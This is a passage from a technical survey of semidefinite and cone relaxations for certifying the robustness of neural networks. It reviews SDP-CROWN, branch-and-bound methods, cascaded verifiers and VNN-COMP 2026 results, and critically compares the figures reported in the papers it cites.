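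They tested the method on random networks with equal numbers of inputs and hidden units. The table shows upper bounds on the output at ε = 10, computed with one subset per constraint. The second column gives the exact maximum or the best known lower bound on it.

| Hidden units | Maximum or lower limit | Level 1 | Subsets of 4 | Subsets of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.63 | 3.51 | 3.00 | 2.74 |
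| 10 | 3.49 | 4.88 | 4.69 | 4.48 |
| 20 | 9.24 | 16.48 | 16.03 | 15.48 |
| 50 | 27.34 | 73.59 | 72.10 | 69.92 |

The benefit shrinks quickly as the network grows, because each subset covers a smaller share of the variables. With 50 units, subsets of eight closed only 8% of the gap and quadrupled the solving time from 82 to 333 seconds. At ε = 0.1, which is closer to a robustness test, they closed 2%.

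The method did better on Lipschitz constants. With five hidden units and ε = 10, it lowered the bound from 0.44 to the exact value of 0.38. With 40 units it closed 17% of the gap. Chen and colleagues conclude that adapting the approach to large real networks remains a big challenge.

### Layers defined by an equation

Polynomial constraints can also describe networks that have no sequence of layers. A deep equilibrium model has one hidden layer whose output z feeds back into itself:

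z = max(0, Wz + Ux + b).

To evaluate the network, one solves this equation for z, but some weights allow several solutions. With one unit, a feedback weight of 2 and an outside input of −1, the equation is z = max(0, 2z − 1), and both z = 0 and z = 1 satisfy it. Monotone equilibrium models guarantee exactly one solution by requiring vᵀ(I − W)v ≥ c‖v‖² for some c > 0 and every vector v. For one unit, this means the feedback weight must be below 1.

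Chen, Magron and colleagues (2021), in *Semialgebraic Representation of Monotone Deep Equilibrium Models and Applications to Certification*, apply the usual quadratic description of a ReLU to this equation. The output z now appears on both sides, but the constraints are still quadratic:

z ≥ 0, z ≥ Wz + Ux + b, z(z − Wz − Ux − b) = 0.

They built three level-1 programs from these constraints. One bounds the margin directly, one bounds the Lipschitz constant, and one encloses the outputs in an ellipsoid. The size of the margin program depends only on the numbers of inputs and hidden units.

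On MNIST, all three programs outperformed the only earlier certificate for these models, a Lipschitz bound computed from the weights, and the margin program was the most efficient. The models appeared much more robust to ℓ2 than to ℓ∞ changes. Part of that difference would occur in any network at equal ε, since the ℓ2 ball of radius ε lies inside the ℓ∞ box.

### Binary networks

A binary neural network has weights of 1 or −1, sometimes also 0, and hidden units that output 1 or −1. These networks need little memory and computation, so they suit small devices such as drones. Exact verifiers usually translate them into logical formulas or integer programs, whose solving time can grow very quickly with the network's size.

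Polynomial methods suit binary networks for several reasons. The equation y² = 1 fixes every squared activation, so the relaxation cannot inflate the squares as it does for ReLU units. The equation also reduces the number of monomials, which shrinks the level-2 matrix in the sign example from ten rows to seven. Rounding errors are another reason to prefer semidefinite bounds to integer programming. An integer-programming solver can assign the wrong sign to a unit whose weighted sum is almost zero, and this can change the result. With a semidefinite bound, a rigorous correction at the end can account for rounding errors.

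Yang and colleagues obtain some of the benefit of level 2 while keeping the matrices of level 1. For a unit y = sign(a), they replace ya ≥ 0 with the stronger pair

(y + 1)a ≥ 0 and (y − 1)a ≥ 0.

They also add two products of inequalities that always hold. In the small example, one is (y + 1)(2 − x₁ − x₂) ≥ 0. Adding it to (y − 1)(x₁ + x₂) ≥ 0 gives 2(y − x₁ − x₂ + 1) ≥ 0, which proves the exact bound without level 2. The resulting program is always at least as tight as both plain level 1 and the linear relaxation.

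The improvement is large on random networks with dense weights. On one such network, with 500 inputs and two hidden layers of 100 neurons each, the linear and plain level-1 lower bounds were −77.9 and −78.6, while the tightened bound was −27.2. The tightened program took only about 10% longer to solve than plain level 1.

The main comparison uses MNIST networks with two hidden layers of 500 units. The table shows how many of 100 images each method proved robust on the network with sparser weights, and the average time per image. The integer-programming solver had a limit of 600 seconds. The ℓ∞ radii are in grey levels out of 255, and the ℓ2 radii are 255 times the distance between images with pixels scaled from −1 to 1.

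| Attack and radius | Linear relaxation | Tightened level 1 | Integer programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞, 0.25 | 83 | 91 (3.6 s) | 95 (0.04 s) |
| ℓ∞, 0.5 | 31 | 60 (6.7 s) | 94 (1.2 s) |
| ℓ∞, 1 | 1 | 21 (11 s) | 50 (252 s) |
| ℓ∞, 1.5 | 0 | 6 (38 s) | 12 (428 s) |
| ℓ2, 10 | – | 70 (5.2 s) | 93 (33 s) |
| ℓ2, 20 | – | 36 (20 s) | 30 (447 s) |
| ℓ2, 30 | – | 13 (34 s) | 6 (556 s) |

Integer programming certified more images at every ℓ∞ radius and found some images that were not robust, which a relaxation cannot do. The semidefinite method certified more images than integer programming at the two larger ℓ2 radii. The curved ℓ2 ball turns the exact problem into a harder, nonlinear integer program, while only one constraint changes in the SDP. On the network with denser weights, the semidefinite method certified more images than integer programming only at the largest ℓ2 radius.

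Yang and colleagues report that the semidefinite method had average speed-ups over integer programming of 4.5 times for ℓ∞ attacks and 11.4 times for ℓ2 attacks. These averages include images on which the semidefinite method stopped quickly without a proof. On the images it certified, integer programming was faster in five of the seven ℓ∞ settings across the two networks, but slower in five of the six ℓ2 settings. The semidefinite method has a clear advantage on a few hard ℓ∞ cases. At a radius of 1.75, it certified two images on which integer programming timed out.

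All the ℓ∞ radii in these tests are tiny. The largest in the table is 1.5 grey levels, whereas the 2018 MNIST experiments used ε = 0.1, or about 25 grey levels. A radius below 1 grey level permits no change to an image stored in whole grey levels, so results at such radii matter only for inputs that can vary continuously.

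## Can much of the tightness be had without a full semidefinite program?

The semidefinite bound is tighter than the linear bound because P ⪰ 0 jointly limits the squared lengths of all the vectors in a layer. A verifier can impose a similar limit without a large matrix. In 2025, SDP-CROWN reduced the limit to one ball per layer and added the result to linear bound propagation. Methods published in 2026 either keep a few 2×2 blocks of the matrix or solve the full program only for cases that faster bounds cannot settle.

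### A linear bound from one ball constraint

At each layer of its backward pass, linear bound propagation has a weighted sum of ReLU outputs, Σ c_i z_i, and needs a linear function of the units' inputs a_i that is never smaller:

Σ_i c_i max(0, a_i) ≤ Σ_i g_i a_i + h.

The triangle relaxation gives the slopes g_i and the constant h one unit at a time. Suppose we also know that the vector a lies in a ball, ‖a − â‖ ≤ ρ. For given slopes, the best constant is the largest value of Σ(c_i z_i − g_i a_i) over that ball.

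*SDP-CROWN* bounds this maximum with a small semidefinite relaxation. It splits each a_i into a positive part z_i and a negative part n_i, so that a_i = z_i − n_i and z_i n_i = 0. With Z_i and N_i standing in for the squares of the two parts, the ball becomes

Σ_i [Z_i + N_i − 2â_i(z_i − n_i)] ≤ ρ² − ‖â‖².

Each unit also has its own positive semidefinite matrix, with rows

(1, z_i, n_i), (z_i, Z_i, 0), (n_i, 0, N_i).

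No matrix entry links two units, so the ball is the only constraint that couples them.

Give the ball constraint the multiplier λ/2. The Lagrangian then splits into one problem per unit, which is to maximise

A_i z_i + B_i n_i − ½λ(Z_i + N_i), where A_i = c_i − g_i + λâ_i and B_i = g_i − λâ_i.

When Z_i and N_i are positive, the matrix condition is the same as z_i²/Z_i + n_i²/N_i ≤ 1. The relaxation can therefore divide a total weight of 1 between the unit being active and being inactive. Putting all the weight on the better case is optimal, and the maximum is φ_i²/(2λ), where φ_i is the largest of A_i, B_i and 0. Adding up the units gives

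h = ½[λ(ρ² − ‖â‖²) + (1/λ) Σ_i φ_i²].

The paper bounds the output from below, so its formula is the same with the signs reversed. Any slopes and any λ > 0 give a valid bound, so the verifier does not need a semidefinite solver.

### How the bound enters the backward pass

Take the two-neuron network again, with z₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂), z₂ = max(0, x₁ − x₂) and input changes of Euclidean length at most ε. The two weighted sums lie in a ball of radius √2 ε around 0. The triangle relaxation gives both units a slope of ½ and a total constant of √2 ε, so

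z₁ + z₂ ≤ x₁ + √2 ε ≤ 2.41ε.

SDP-CROWN keeps these slopes and replaces only the constant. Here φ₁ = φ₂ = ½, and λ = 1/(2ε) gives h = ε. The bound becomes x₁ + ε, which is at most 2ε, the true maximum.

In a deeper network, the verifier makes this replacement at every layer and passes the slopes back as usual. *SDP-CROWN* gives the example of a network with two hidden layers that computes −|x₁ − x₂| on a ball of radius 1 around (1, 1). Ordinary propagation gives a lower bound of −2, and the new constants raise it to −√2, the exact minimum.

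Each layer needs its own ball. A ReLU never increases the distance between two points, so the radius is at most ε times the product of the norms ‖W‖ of the weight matrices up to that layer. The centre is the layer's value at the clean input, but the paper's formula multiplies the clean input by the weight matrices and leaves out the ReLUs, so the resulting ball may not contain the layer's true values.

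The method adds only one parameter λ per layer and tunes it by gradient steps along with the slopes.

### The factor of √n and the role of ℓ2

If the ball is centred at 0, the best λ gives h = ρ√(Σφ_i²). The triangle relaxation treats each a_i as an independent number between −ρ and ρ, and its constant is ρΣφ_i. The new constant is therefore smaller by a factor between 1 and √n, reaching √n when all the φ_i are equal. By the paper's theorem, √n is the maximum improvement, although the paper at one point calls it the minimum. The theorem covers only one layer of ReLUs that act directly on the inputs, and the factor applies to the constant h rather than the whole bound.

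Under an ℓ∞ attack, the inputs fill a box. The smallest ball around a box of half-width ε has radius √n ε, and √n ε√(Σφ_i²) is never less than εΣφ_i. So the ball has no advantage over the box when the ReLUs act directly on the inputs.

Weights can restore some of the advantage. In the two-neuron example over a box, the weighted sums lie in a ball of radius 2ε, and the method gives a bound of (1 + √2)ε, which matches the full semidefinite program and is tighter than the linear bound of 3ε. But the weight matrix in that example stretches every input by the same factor. In a trained network, the ball must be large enough for the most stretched direction, and for a 784-pixel image its radius is already 28ε before the weights are applied. The experiments in *SDP-CROWN* all use ℓ2 attacks.

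### Results up to 65,000 units

The table gives verified accuracy on 200 images per network, in percent. Unit counts include the inputs and class scores. α-CROWN, the method that SDP-CROWN modifies, is linear bound propagation with tuned slopes. The branch-and-bound column gives the best result from three verifiers with a limit of 300 seconds. "Norm product" certifies an image with a Lipschitz bound found by multiplying the norms of the weight matrices.

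| Network | Units | ℓ2 radius | Survived PGD | α-CROWN | Branch and bound | Norm product | SDP-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 994 | 1.0 | 54 | 1.5 | 41 | 29 | 32.5 (2.5 s) |
| MNIST, ConvSmall | 5,598 | 0.3 | 84.5 | 0 | 19.5 | 77.5 | 81.5 (12 s) |
| MNIST, ConvLarge | 48,858 | 0.3 | 84 | 0 | 0 | 77 | 79.5 (88 s) |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-A | 9,326 | 24/255 | 55.5 | 7.5 | 20 | 39 | 49 (12 s) |
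| CIFAR-10, CNN-B | 15,876 | 24/255 | 59.5 | 0 | 3 | 33 | 49.5 (16 s) |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-C | 5,650 | 24/255 | 47 | 24.5 | 36 | 36.5 | 42.5 (10 s) |
| CIFAR-10, ConvSmall | 7,934 | 24/255 | 52.5 | 6 | 18 | 33 | 43.5 (9 s) |
| CIFAR-10, ConvDeep | 9,838 | 24/255 | 50.5 | 22.5 | 31.5 | 39.5 | 46 (25 s) |
| CIFAR-10, ConvLarge | 65,546 | 8/255 | 72.5 | 2.5 | 6 | 47.5 | 63.5 (73 s) |

The last network has 2.47 million parameters, far more than the semidefinite solvers described so far can handle. SDP-CROWN comes within 10 points of the PGD figure on every convolutional network.

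Much of this success comes from retraining every network to have a Lipschitz constant of about 1, which keeps the balls small. Multiplying norms is already a strong method on such networks, and SDP-CROWN improves on it by 2.5 to 16.5 points. The retraining also lowers clean accuracy, to 79% on the fully connected MNIST network and to between 51% and 74% on CIFAR-10.

According to its abstract, SDP-CROWN approaches the tightness of full semidefinite bounds, but the paper compares the two on only one network. On that network, SDP-CROWN certified 32.5% of images, fewer than branch and bound did, while Chiu and Zhang's low-rank solver certified 53%, taking about 18 minutes per image.

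### Keeping the shape of each layer

SDP-CROWN is much weaker on networks trained without a limit on the norms. Chiu and colleagues traced this to two causes. First, a weight matrix turns a ball into a tilted ellipsoid, which SDP-CROWN encloses in a ball or an axis-aligned ellipsoid. This enclosure can be far too wide in directions where the true set is narrow. Second, SDP-CROWN takes its slopes from the triangle relaxation, and these may not suit the smaller set.

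The new method, affine-image SDP-CROWN, keeps the equation a = Wx + b as a constraint, with x in the previous layer's ellipsoid, and optimises the slopes freely. This brings back a large semidefinite condition, now on a matrix built from the multipliers and WᵀW. The method replaces it with a stricter condition that requires only sums. Each diagonal entry must be at least the sum of the absolute values of the other entries in its row, which guarantees that a symmetric matrix is positive semidefinite. Rescaling the rows and columns first makes this test less conservative, and the method tunes the scaling too. In a convolutional layer most entries of WᵀW are zero, which suits a GPU.

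The table shows the verified accuracy, in percent, on five networks trained without a limit on the norms.

| Network | ℓ2 radius | Survived PGD | Earlier branch and bound | SDP-CROWN | Affine-image version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary training | 0.15 | 98 | 30.5 | 42 | 69 (10 s) |
| MNIST, adversarial training | 0.25 | 98.5 | 3.5 | 33 | 90.5 (4 s) |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary training | 8/255 | 75.5 | 25 | 34.5 | 51.5 (21 s) |
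| CIFAR-10, CNN-A-Adv | 32/255 | 63.5 | 13.5 | 9 | 39.5 (25 s) |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-A-Adv4 | 32/255 | 53 | 13.5 | 14.5 | 37.5 (21 s) |

Multiplying norms certified nothing on any of these networks, so the improvement here does come from the bound.

The comparison does not include a full semidefinite solver, but both papers report results on the same small fully connected MNIST network. The affine-image version certified 44% of images there in about 2 seconds, between SDP-CROWN's 32.5% and the low-rank solver's 53%. Chiu and colleagues found that only 50.5% of images survive PGD on this network. A correct proof rules out any successful attack, so the 53% and 50.5% figures conflict if they describe the same 200 images, as other matching results suggest. At least five of the low-rank solver's 106 certificates would then be wrong. Otherwise, the set-ups differ in a way that neither paper mentions.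 In either case, the affine-image bound seems to recover most of what the full program can prove on this network.

Chiu and colleagues also extend the formula to other norms, including ℓ∞, though their main experiments use only ℓ2.

### Small blocks in place of one large matrix

For ℓ∞ attacks, *Certified Robustness via Sparse Second-Order Cone Relaxations* (Maleki, Sadig and colleagues, 2026) keeps selected pieces of the semidefinite program. A second-order cone constraint has the form ‖u‖ ≤ t, where u and t are linear in the variables. Solvers handle these constraints much faster than large matrix conditions. Conditions on 2×2 blocks fit this form because a matrix with rows (p, q) and (q, r) is positive semidefinite exactly when ‖(2q, p − r)‖ ≤ p + r.

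The relaxation starts from the triangle inequalities for every unit and adds three things:

- **Products.** Each selected product ab gets a variable w. Multiplying the limits on a by the limits on b gives four linear inequalities on w, known as the McCormick envelope. These are RLT cuts.
- **Blocks.** Variables A ≥ a² and B ≥ b² stand in for the squares, and the matrix with rows (A, w) and (w, B) must be positive semidefinite.
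- **The ReLU equation.** The square of a unit's output z equals Σ_k W_k x_k z. Selected products enter this sum as variables, and interval arithmetic bounds the total of the rest.

The standard setting selects up to 16 products between neighbouring layers, 8 within the current layer and 8 within the previous one. A score based on the weights and interval widths ranks the candidates for each image and wrong class. Adding products never worsens the bound, so the relaxations form a hierarchy between the linear program and the semidefinite one.

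The main test used an MNIST network with one hidden layer of 500 units and gradient-based robust training, at ε = 0.1. Of 65 images, the linear method certified 8 (12.31%), the cone program 34 (52.31%) and the semidefinite program 56 (86.15%). The cone program took 0.31 minutes per image, and the semidefinite program took 329.

### How much the cone constraints contribute

In the two-neuron example over a box, a cone program that includes all four products of an input and a unit gives a bound of 2√2 ε, or about 2.83ε, which is between the linear 3ε and the semidefinite 2.41ε. If the program leaves out one of the two products for each unit, the bound rises to the linear 3ε, because the interval for the missing product is too wide for the ReLU equation to exclude anything.

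With only 2×2 blocks, products of two values in the same layer cannot tighten the bound, because each product appears only in its own envelope and block, and setting w = ab always satisfies both. In the full semidefinite program, larger parts of the matrix connect these products to the other entries.

In the standard setting, this leaves at most 16 useful products out of the 392,000 between the inputs and the hidden layer of the MNIST network. Each unit's ReLU equation contains 784 products, nearly all of them in the interval remainder. So few useful products seem unlikely to raise the certified share from 12% to 52%.

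A more likely explanation is that the two programs differ in their linear part. The cone program contains the triangle relaxation and solves it to optimality. The linear method comes from work on fast dual bounds, which can stop short of the optimum. Earlier papers used linear relaxations to certify 35% to 42% of images on networks of this design at the same radius. Maleki and colleagues do not report results for the cone program with its products removed, which would show whether this explanation is correct.

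### The comparison with α,β-CROWN

Maleki and colleagues also compared the cone program with α,β-CROWN on convolutional networks trained to be easy to certify. Of the 18 settings in which both tools finished, the cone program certified more images in 14, the same number in three and fewer in one. Its largest lead was 2.67 percentage points, or 8 images out of 300.

α,β-CROWN ran under tight limits: 120 seconds per wrong class, at most 10,000 subproblems and a graphics card with 12 gigabytes of memory. The average times were similar on MNIST, at 43 seconds per image for the cone program and 40 for α,β-CROWN. On CIFAR-10 the cone program took 305 seconds against 120. With leads this small, a longer limit could easily reverse the order.

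In two more experiments, on MNIST networks trained at ε = 0.1 and tested at 0.15, α,β-CROWN ran out of memory even with smaller batches. The cone program finished and certified 8.00% and 7.33% of images, while PGD attacks failed on about a third. The cone program's size is fixed in advance, whereas an exact search can keep generating subproblems. Maleki and colleagues acknowledge that more memory or other settings might let α,β-CROWN finish.

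### Trying fast bounds first

One valid proof is enough, so a verifier can run a fast method first and pass on only the images it fails to certify. If the fast method takes time T₁ and certifies a share p of the images, and the slow method takes T₂, the average time is

T₁ + (1 − p)T₂.

The first stage saves time whenever T₁ is less than pT₂, which is nearly always true when T₂ is several hours.

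*Cascading Robustness Verification* ran a linear method before the semidefinite program on two MNIST networks at ε = 0.1. The linear method certified 42% of images on the gradient-trained network and 82% on the LP-trained one, and the reported savings were the same percentages. Trying looser versions of the semidefinite program before the full one raised the savings to 66% and 89.5%. The cascade certified 88% of images on each network, as many as the semidefinite program alone.

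These savings appear to be calculated from the formula rather than measured, since every reported time matches it. The calculation assumes that the images passed on take an average time. The paper also gives identical semidefinite accuracies and times for the two networks at all four radii tested, so the semidefinite program may have been run on only one of them.

A cascade can certify more images than its slowest stage alone. On the gradient-trained network at ε = 0.25, the semidefinite program certified 22% of images, the linear method 14% and the cascade 36%. The cascade's figure is the sum of the other two, so the two methods must have certified entirely different images. The paper attributes this to the semidefinite solver, which often failed to converge.

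Maleki and colleagues apply the same idea to each wrong class separately. If a linear bound rules out eight of an image's nine wrong classes, the procedure solves one semidefinite program instead of nine. It also stops as soon as the last stage fails to rule out a class, because the image can no longer be certified. The table gives their results on the 500-unit network, where all the procedures certified 86.15% of images.

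| Order of methods | Decision per | Looser SDPs first | Minutes per image | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semidefinite only | – | No | 329 | – |
| Linear, semidefinite | Image | Yes | 168 | 49% |
| Cone, semidefinite | Image | Yes | 92 | 72% |
| Linear, cone, semidefinite | Class | No | 71 | 79% |
| Linear, cone, semidefinite | Class | Yes | 45 | 86% |

The two image-level times again match the formula, but the class-level times do not follow from it. Whatever the source of the cone program's strength, it is a good early stage because it takes under 20 seconds and settles about half the images.

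However, the 329-minute baseline is slow. The layer-based program of Batten and colleagues took about 57 minutes per image on a network of the same design, without a cascade. A cascade ending with that program should save a similar share of those 57 minutes, since the early stages would still be short by comparison.

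## How do semidefinite bounds work inside an exact search?

When a relaxation leaves an image undecided, branch and bound splits the problem into cases and bounds each case separately. A case with a negative bound contains no adversarial example, so the search discards it and splits the remaining cases further. If no cases remain, the image is robust. At any point, the largest bound among the cases is a valid bound for the whole problem.

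### Splitting on neurons or on inputs

A verifier can split the permitted inputs, for example by halving one pixel's interval. It can also split on an unstable neuron, assuming that the weighted sum a is at least zero in one case and at most zero in the other. The ReLU constraints z ≥ 0, z ≥ a and z(z − a) = 0 then reduce to z = a in the first case and z = 0 in the second. The quadratic constraint disappears, and P no longer needs a row and column for the neuron. Once the search fixes every unstable neuron, the bound is exact.

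The two-neuron example over a box shows how much the choice of split matters. The true maximum of z₁ + z₂ is 2ε, and for each split the table gives the larger of the bounds on the resulting cases.

| Split | Linear bound | Semidefinite bound |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3ε | 2.41ε |
| Fix one neuron | 3ε | 2.31ε |
| Halve the interval of x₁ | 2.67ε | 2.41ε |
| Halve the interval of x₂ | 2.67ε | 2.19ε |
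| Fix both neurons | 2ε | 2ε |

Fixing one neuron improves only the semidefinite bound, and halving the interval of x₁ improves only the linear bound, so a good branching rule for one relaxation can be a poor one for the other.

Each fixed neuron also makes the semidefinite program slightly smaller. For two neighbouring layers of 100 units, the matrix has order 201. Fixing ten of these units reduces the work of inverting it by about 14%, while ten levels of splitting can create 1,024 cases. For a first layer with 784 inputs and 100 units, the reduction is about 3%, because the inputs stay in the matrix. The actual reduction may be larger, since each split can also narrow the activation bounds of later layers and make more neurons stable.

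### Which split reduces the gap most?

Anderson, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Optimal Branching of Linear and Semidefinite Relaxations*, looked for the best split in a network with one hidden layer. They proved that splitting never loosens either relaxation. For the linear relaxation, they bound the gap by

Σ_i max(0, c_i) · (−l_i u_i)/(u_i − l_i),

where c_i is the weight of unit i in the margin, and l_i and u_i are the limits on its weighted sum. Each term is the unit's largest overshoot in the triangle relaxation, multiplied by its weight. Splitting on a unit removes its term, so the rule is to split on the unit with the largest term.

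This formula assumes that the relaxation and the original problem have the same worst-case input, and it gives only an upper bound on the gap. In the two-neuron example, the bound is 2ε before the first split and ε afterwards, but the actual gap is ε both times.

Minimising the actual gap is harder. Anderson and colleagues proved that choosing the best set of a given number of first-layer neurons to split is NP-hard. Their proof uses the Min-K-Union problem, which asks for the K sets in a collection that have the smallest union. The chosen sets correspond to the neurons that remain relaxed, and the best neurons to leave relaxed are hard to find because their effects overlap. A verifier that splits on one neuron at a time can try them all, but it must solve two linear programs for each.

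For the semidefinite relaxation, they use the rank-1 gap, which adds up the squared distances of the input vectors from the line through **e**. Each input vector lies in a ball of radius ½(u_k − l_k), where l_k and u_k are now the limits on input k, so the rank-1 gap is at most

¼ Σ_k (u_k − l_k)².

Dividing one interval into p equal parts divides its term by p², and no other division into p parts does better. But all intervals have the same width under an ℓ∞ attack, so this bound does not determine which input to split. A second bound, on the relaxation gap itself, is proportional to the largest absolute value that any input can take. It leads to a rule that splits the input that can reach that value. The theorem behind this rule is weak because it guarantees a smaller bound in only one of the two halves, and the overall bound is the larger of the two. The rule also ignores the weights.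 In the example, x₁ and x₂ have the same limits, but only splitting x₂ improves the semidefinite bound.

Anderson and colleagues tested a single split on networks with random weights, using one network per setting. With 100 hidden units and normally distributed weights, the split tightened the semidefinite bound by 12% for 5 inputs but by only 0.03% for 100 inputs. A small gain is expected with many inputs, since halving one of 784 pixel intervals lowers the bound on the rank-1 gap by about 0.1%. In networks with 5 inputs and hidden layers of 10 units, splitting tightened the linear bound by 31% with one hidden layer and by almost nothing with three or more. It tightened the semidefinite bound by 5% to 20% with two to six hidden layers. Splitting the inputs of a semidefinite program thus looks most useful for deep, narrow networks with few inputs, a common shape for controllers. In every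 setting, the semidefinite bound without a split was tighter than the linear bound with one.

The journal version by Anderson, Ma and colleagues (2025) extends the linear rule to networks with many layers, where it performs about as well as earlier leading rules on large benchmarks. It also reports that splitting significantly raised the share of certified inputs on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a breast cancer dataset.

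### Branching on eigenvectors

In their 2023 branch-and-bound method, Lan and colleagues split on a weighted sum of a neuron's output and its inputs. The sum comes from the neuron's ReLU equation, which for a neuron with constant b is

z² − Σ_k W_k x_k z = bz.

The matrix of the quadratic form on the left has one negative eigenvalue, so the left-hand side equals μs² − νt², where μ and ν are positive and s and t are weighted sums whose weights come from the eigenvectors.

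The relaxation replaces s² and t² with variables S ≥ s² and T ≥ t², so the ReLU equation becomes μS − νT = bz. If T = t², then

μs² − νt² ≤ μS − νT = bz,

which means that z(z − a) ≤ 0. Together with z ≥ 0 and z ≥ a, this makes the neuron satisfy its ReLU equation exactly. Requiring T = t² for every neuron would therefore make the whole relaxation exact.

That condition is not convex, so Lan and colleagues replace it with the same kind of chord as in Ma and Sojoudi's sequential cuts, T ≤ (l + u)t − lu, where l and u are the limits on t. They add one such constraint per neuron to the layer-based program of Batten and colleagues. The search then repeats three steps:

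1. Take the open case with the largest bound on the margin, and stop if that bound is negative.
2. Find the neuron with the largest error ν(T − t²).
3. Halve the interval of its t and solve the two new programs.

The chord exceeds t² by at most (u − l)²/4, so halving the interval divides the largest possible error by four. For example, if t = 0 and the interval is [−1, 2], the chord limits T to at most 2. Splitting the interval at its midpoint lowers that limit to 0.5. In the two-neuron example, the chords alone leave the bound at 2.41ε, but the first split excludes the solution that attains it from both halves.

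Lan and colleagues proved that the bound is never looser than the layer-based one and never crosses the true margin. Repeated halving shrinks all the errors towards zero, so the bound converges to the true margin. It may not get there in finitely many steps, but this matters only if the margin is exactly zero. A more practical limitation is that the algorithm does not search for adversarial examples, so if an image is not robust, it keeps splitting until it reaches its iteration limit. Splitting also does not make the matrices smaller, because it changes only the limits on t.

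The table shows what percentage of the first 100 test images each method verified and its average time per image. β-CROWN used a GPU.

| Network | ε | Survived PGD | Layer-based | With branch and bound | β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 5 hidden layers of 100 | 0.026 | 91 | 75 (1,034 s) | 80 (1,379 s) | 78 (238 s) |
| MNIST, 8 hidden layers of 100 | 0.026 | 86 | 35 (446 s) | 47 (625 s) | 69 (461 s) |
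| MNIST, 5 hidden layers of 200 | 0.015 | 96 | 92 (3,180 s) | 93 (3,875 s) | 84 (190 s) |
| CIFAR-10, 2 hidden layers of 20 | 2/255 | 20 | 17 (3,663 s) | 18 (5,315 s) | 17 (0.3 s) |

The search verified one more image than the layer-based program on the adversarially trained network from the 2018 experiments. It verified no more on the other two networks, where the layer-based program had already reached the PGD figure.

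The search increased the average time by less than 50% on every network, even though a single split adds two semidefinite programs, so most searches must have been very short. Some of the improvement may come from the chord constraints alone, but the paper does not report results without branching or the number of splits. The RLT cuts from 2022 verified more images on the first two networks without a search, though they took longer. On these networks, a tighter relaxation seems to have helped more than a short search with a looser one.

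### Integer variables

In the usual mixed-integer formulation, each unstable neuron has a variable δ that is 1 if the neuron is active and 0 otherwise, with the constraints

z ≤ uδ and z ≤ a − l(1 − δ).

If δ can take fractional values, these constraints reduce to the upper edge of the triangle relaxation. A mixed-integer solver that branches on δ therefore does branch and bound over neurons with linear bounds.

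The joint program of Boyer and colleagues combines a semidefinite relaxation with integer variables that select a wrong class. They suggest using it inside a branch-and-bound search, which they have not yet built. This search could cover all wrong classes at once, whereas existing searches usually handle one at a time. They expect the program's tighter bounds to avoid much of the branching that weak linear bounds cause. They also expect the programs to take less computation at deeper levels, where more neurons are stable and can be removed, although removing active neurons loosens the relaxation.

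### A few expensive cases or many cheap ones

Each extra level of splitting can double the number of cases, so a semidefinite bound that takes R times as long as a linear one has to save about log₂ R levels to finish in the same time. On the LP-trained MNIST network, the layer-based semidefinite program took 260 seconds per image, compared with 0.1 seconds for β-CROWN, and verified no more images. At that ratio, the semidefinite bound would have to save more than 11 levels.

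Semidefinite bounds can do better than linear bounds when the linear ones are so loose that splitting barely helps. On the gradient-trained network, the layer-based semidefinite program verified more images than β-CROWN, though it took about 100 times as long. Relaxations of intermediate tightness are another option. *Complete Verification via Multi-Neuron Relaxation Guided Branch-and-Bound* uses constraints on groups of neurons to reduce the number of cases, then solves the remaining cases on a GPU. It reports certification gains of up to 28% on networks with higher accuracy than earlier work had considered.

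A GPU can compute linear bounds for many cases in parallel because every case needs the same matrix multiplications. α,β-CROWN uses this parallelism, tunes the slopes of its linear bounds by gradient ascent, and includes the split constraints directly in the propagation. It also adds cutting planes and can switch to a mixed-integer solver for smaller networks. The same propagation code handles convolutional and residual networks, Transformers, and functions such as sigmoid. Lan and colleagues, by contrast, solved each case with MOSEK's interior-point method. Looser linear bounds increase the number of cases but do not prevent an eventual proof, because they become exact once every neuron is fixed.

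### The 2026 competition

Thirteen tools took part in VNN-COMP 2026, and none of their descriptions mentions a semidefinite relaxation. The tools rely mainly on linear bound propagation, other polyhedral enclosures, and linear or integer programming. Ladner and colleagues conclude that GPU-based linear bound propagation with branch and bound again performed best.

In the regular track, α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 of 3,373 instances, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Vibecheck, which its developers wrote in two months with an AI coding assistant, solved 3,108. SuperSimple, a deliberately simple baseline that ran an attack and then computed linear bounds without branching, produced only 544 proofs. Branching probably explains much of that difference, although SuperSimple also ran without a GPU and had results on fewer benchmarks.

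The competition's time limits rule out most of the semidefinite methods described so far. The regular track's limit averages about 141 seconds per instance, while the semidefinite search of Lan and colleagues averaged at least 284 seconds per image on every network they tested. Several benchmarks also use networks with millions of parameters. SDP-CROWN would be fast enough, but it is designed for ℓ2 balls, and the competition usually tests robustness over boxes.

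### What would favour semidefinite bounds?

ℓ2 attacks are the clearest opportunity, since Chiu and Zhang's low-rank method already certified more images there than α,β-CROWN without any search. Small control networks are another, because they have few inputs to split and their semidefinite programs are small.

A search would also benefit from warm starts, which reuse the solution of one case to begin solving the next. Interior-point methods are poorly suited to this because their final solution lies very close to the boundary of the feasible set, and a new constraint can exclude it. Dual methods such as SDP-FO avoid this problem because each new case keeps the old constraints and adds one more, so the old multipliers remain valid with a multiplier of zero for the new constraint. The new case therefore starts with the old bound, and the solver only has to lower it below zero. Low-rank solvers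 could similarly start from the previous factor V, though they would first have to repair it if it violated the new constraint.

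## Can a network be trained so that a semidefinite bound certifies it?

The gradient-trained network in the MNIST comparisons is an early example of a network trained to be certifiable. In *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples*, Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) trained it together with its certificate, a semidefinite bound on how fast the margin can change.

They preferred an upper bound on the worst-case loss to an attack because an attack can underestimate that loss. Adversarial training minimises the loss at the inputs the attack finds, so when the attack is weak, training can drift towards weights that merely defeat it. A loose upper bound overestimates the loss, so training moves away from weights that loosen the bound.

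### The gradient certificate

Take a network with one hidden layer and let c_j be the weight of unit j in the margin f of a wrong class. The certificate takes five steps:

1. Between x̄ and any permitted x, each coordinate moves by at most ε. The margin therefore grows by at most ε times the largest value, anywhere in the box, of the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries.
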